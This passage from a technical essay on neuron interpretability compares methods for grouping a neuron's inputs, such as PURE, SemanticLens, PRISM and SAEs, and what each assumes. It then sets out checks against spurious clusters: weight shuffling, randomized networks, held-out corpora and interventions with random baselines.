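Outside models add their own grouping of inputs. For example, neuron 271 in PURE's ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the ears from the windmills, which is a sensible way to sort the pictures for most purposes but splits what seems to be one behaviour.

Dreyer and colleagues found the same tendency in other neurons. Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread outwards from a point, but CLIP groups the neuron's images by the objects they show. Since the researchers used CLIP to score PURE, a clustering that correctly kept the triangles together would have received a lower score. They ask whether the goal should be to separate images that look different or images that the model treats as different.

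"Triangular shapes" is also a human description of the images, so it might be wrong. A neuron could respond to ears and windmills for different reasons that happen to use the same earlier channels. Showing the network plain triangles, or ears and windmill blades with rounded points, would help to decide. CLIP's grouping can't settle the question because it uses no information about neuron 271 except the pictures that activate it.

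Other methods make similar assumptions for text. PRISM's embedding model groups passages by general meaning, and ROTATE assumes that a neuron's concepts can be expressed in the vocabulary. These assumptions are sometimes correct, and they allow the methods to produce descriptions that people can read.

### Groups that people cannot name

A method that avoids outside structure risks finding a real distinction that means nothing to a person. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 1121 in the same network as abstract and difficult to understand, although its contribution vectors may form consistent groups. A language model might treat two kinds of sentence differently because of a statistical regularity that nobody has a word for.

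Such a group is hard to distinguish from an artefact by reading its examples. If a reader can't say what a cluster's members share, the distance threshold may have created the cluster, or the reader may have missed the pattern. Automated explanations don't solve this problem because, as the results from random networks show, they score higher for features that are easy to describe. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring features could discard important ones and keep those that fire on a single word.

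A group of neurons can be tested even if it has no name. We can check whether a neuron's group predicts something that wasn't used to form the groups, such as which neurons in other layers are active or how the model's answer changes when the neuron is switched off. If two unnamed groups consistently differ in these ways, the distinction between them probably plays a part in the model's computation. It would be of limited use to someone who wants an explanation, but it could still help predict the model's behaviour.

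### What each method assumes

The methods that make the fewest assumptions about meaning usually apply to the most kinds of data, but their results are harder to read because someone still has to name what they represent.

| Method | Main assumption | Where it applies | Gives names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron embeddings | The axes of the hidden state divide the input in a meaningful way | MLP neurons, for any kind of data | No |
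| PURE and DUNE | Different meanings arrive through different earlier units | Units whose inputs are other neurons or channels | No |
| CircuitLens | The transcoder's features are suitable units | Language models with trained transcoders | Yes, from a language model |
| SAEs | Activations are sums of a few features at a time | Most layers, given enough data for training | No |
| ROTATE | A clear concept strongly affects only a few tokens | Language models | Yes, as tokens and then descriptions |
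| Network Dissection | The labels include the concepts the neuron detects | Image models, given labelled images | Yes, from the labels |
| SemanticLens | Inputs that are similar to the outside model are similar to the studied one | Data that the outside model can embed | Yes, from text supplied by the user |
| PRISM | Different behaviours occur in passages with different meanings | Language models | Yes, from a language model |
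| NeuronScope | Explanations with similar wording describe the same behaviour | Language models | Yes, from a language model |

Combining methods can reduce this trade-off. For example, a researcher could group inputs by their contribution vectors and then ask a language model to describe the groups, which is largely how CircuitLens works. The descriptions might still be wrong, but they could not change which inputs belong together.

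### Checks for imposed structure

Shuffling the weights tests whether a neuron embedding's groups depend on the neuron at all. The test keeps the same examples but shuffles the entries of $w$ before the multiplication. This controls for uneven weights more exactly than using another neuron's weights would, because shuffling doesn't change the values.

In the worked example, shuffling the weights might turn (3, 3, 0.1) into (3, 0.1, 3). The embeddings would then be (6, 0, 15) and (0, 0.2, 15), with a cosine similarity of 0.93 instead of 0.007. The only other arrangement, (0.1, 3, 3), gives the same similarity. The separation between these two inputs therefore depends on the neuron's actual weights. In a real model, a researcher would repeat the shuffle many times and compare the resulting groups on an independent test. DUNE's random division of weights and the calibration of a score against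 randomized data follow the same logic.

A shuffled neuron still receives hidden states from a trained model. To test what training contributes, one can randomize the whole network, collect new examples for its neurons and cluster those. Heap and colleagues kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix when they randomized, which makes the comparison fairer than arbitrary random weights would. If the clusters in the random network looked just as coherent, their coherence would probably come from the tokens or the architecture. This check would be especially useful for Foote's results, because the first examples to join in his tree shared a key token. A difference between the trained and random networks would show that training had changed the groups, but not that later layers use them.

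Held-out corpora can be used to test whether a neuron's clusters extend beyond the text that produced them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For neuron embeddings, a researcher could form the clusters on web text, collect strong activations from code, novels and legal documents, and assign each new example to the nearest cluster. Examples far from every cluster would suggest that the clusters miss some of the neuron's behaviours. If many of the new examples assigned to a cluster didn't fit its description, either the description would be too narrow or the cluster would combine several behaviours. Another sample of the same web text would test only whether the result was repeatable.

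Interventions come closest to testing what the model uses, but the results of some are known in advance. If we set the first entry of $h_a$ to zero in the worked example, the weighted sum must fall from 6.5 to 0.5, because the embedding already shows that the entry contributed 6. This confirms the arithmetic but adds nothing about the neuron's behaviour. Changing the input itself is more informative. For example, we could remove the dog from a picture but leave its triangular ears, and check whether the neuron responds as we would expect from its supposed behaviour.

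An intervention also needs a random comparison. In the editing test of Korznikov and colleagues, a training procedure chooses which of tens of thousands of features to change, and with so many to choose from, even fixed random directions achieved more than three-quarters of the usual score. Similarly, if switching a neuron off changes the model's answers differently in two clusters of the neuron's inputs, the researcher should also divide the same inputs into two random groups of the same sizes and measure the difference between them. Choosing the clusters on one set of inputs and running the experiment on another would prevent the clusters from being fitted to the result.
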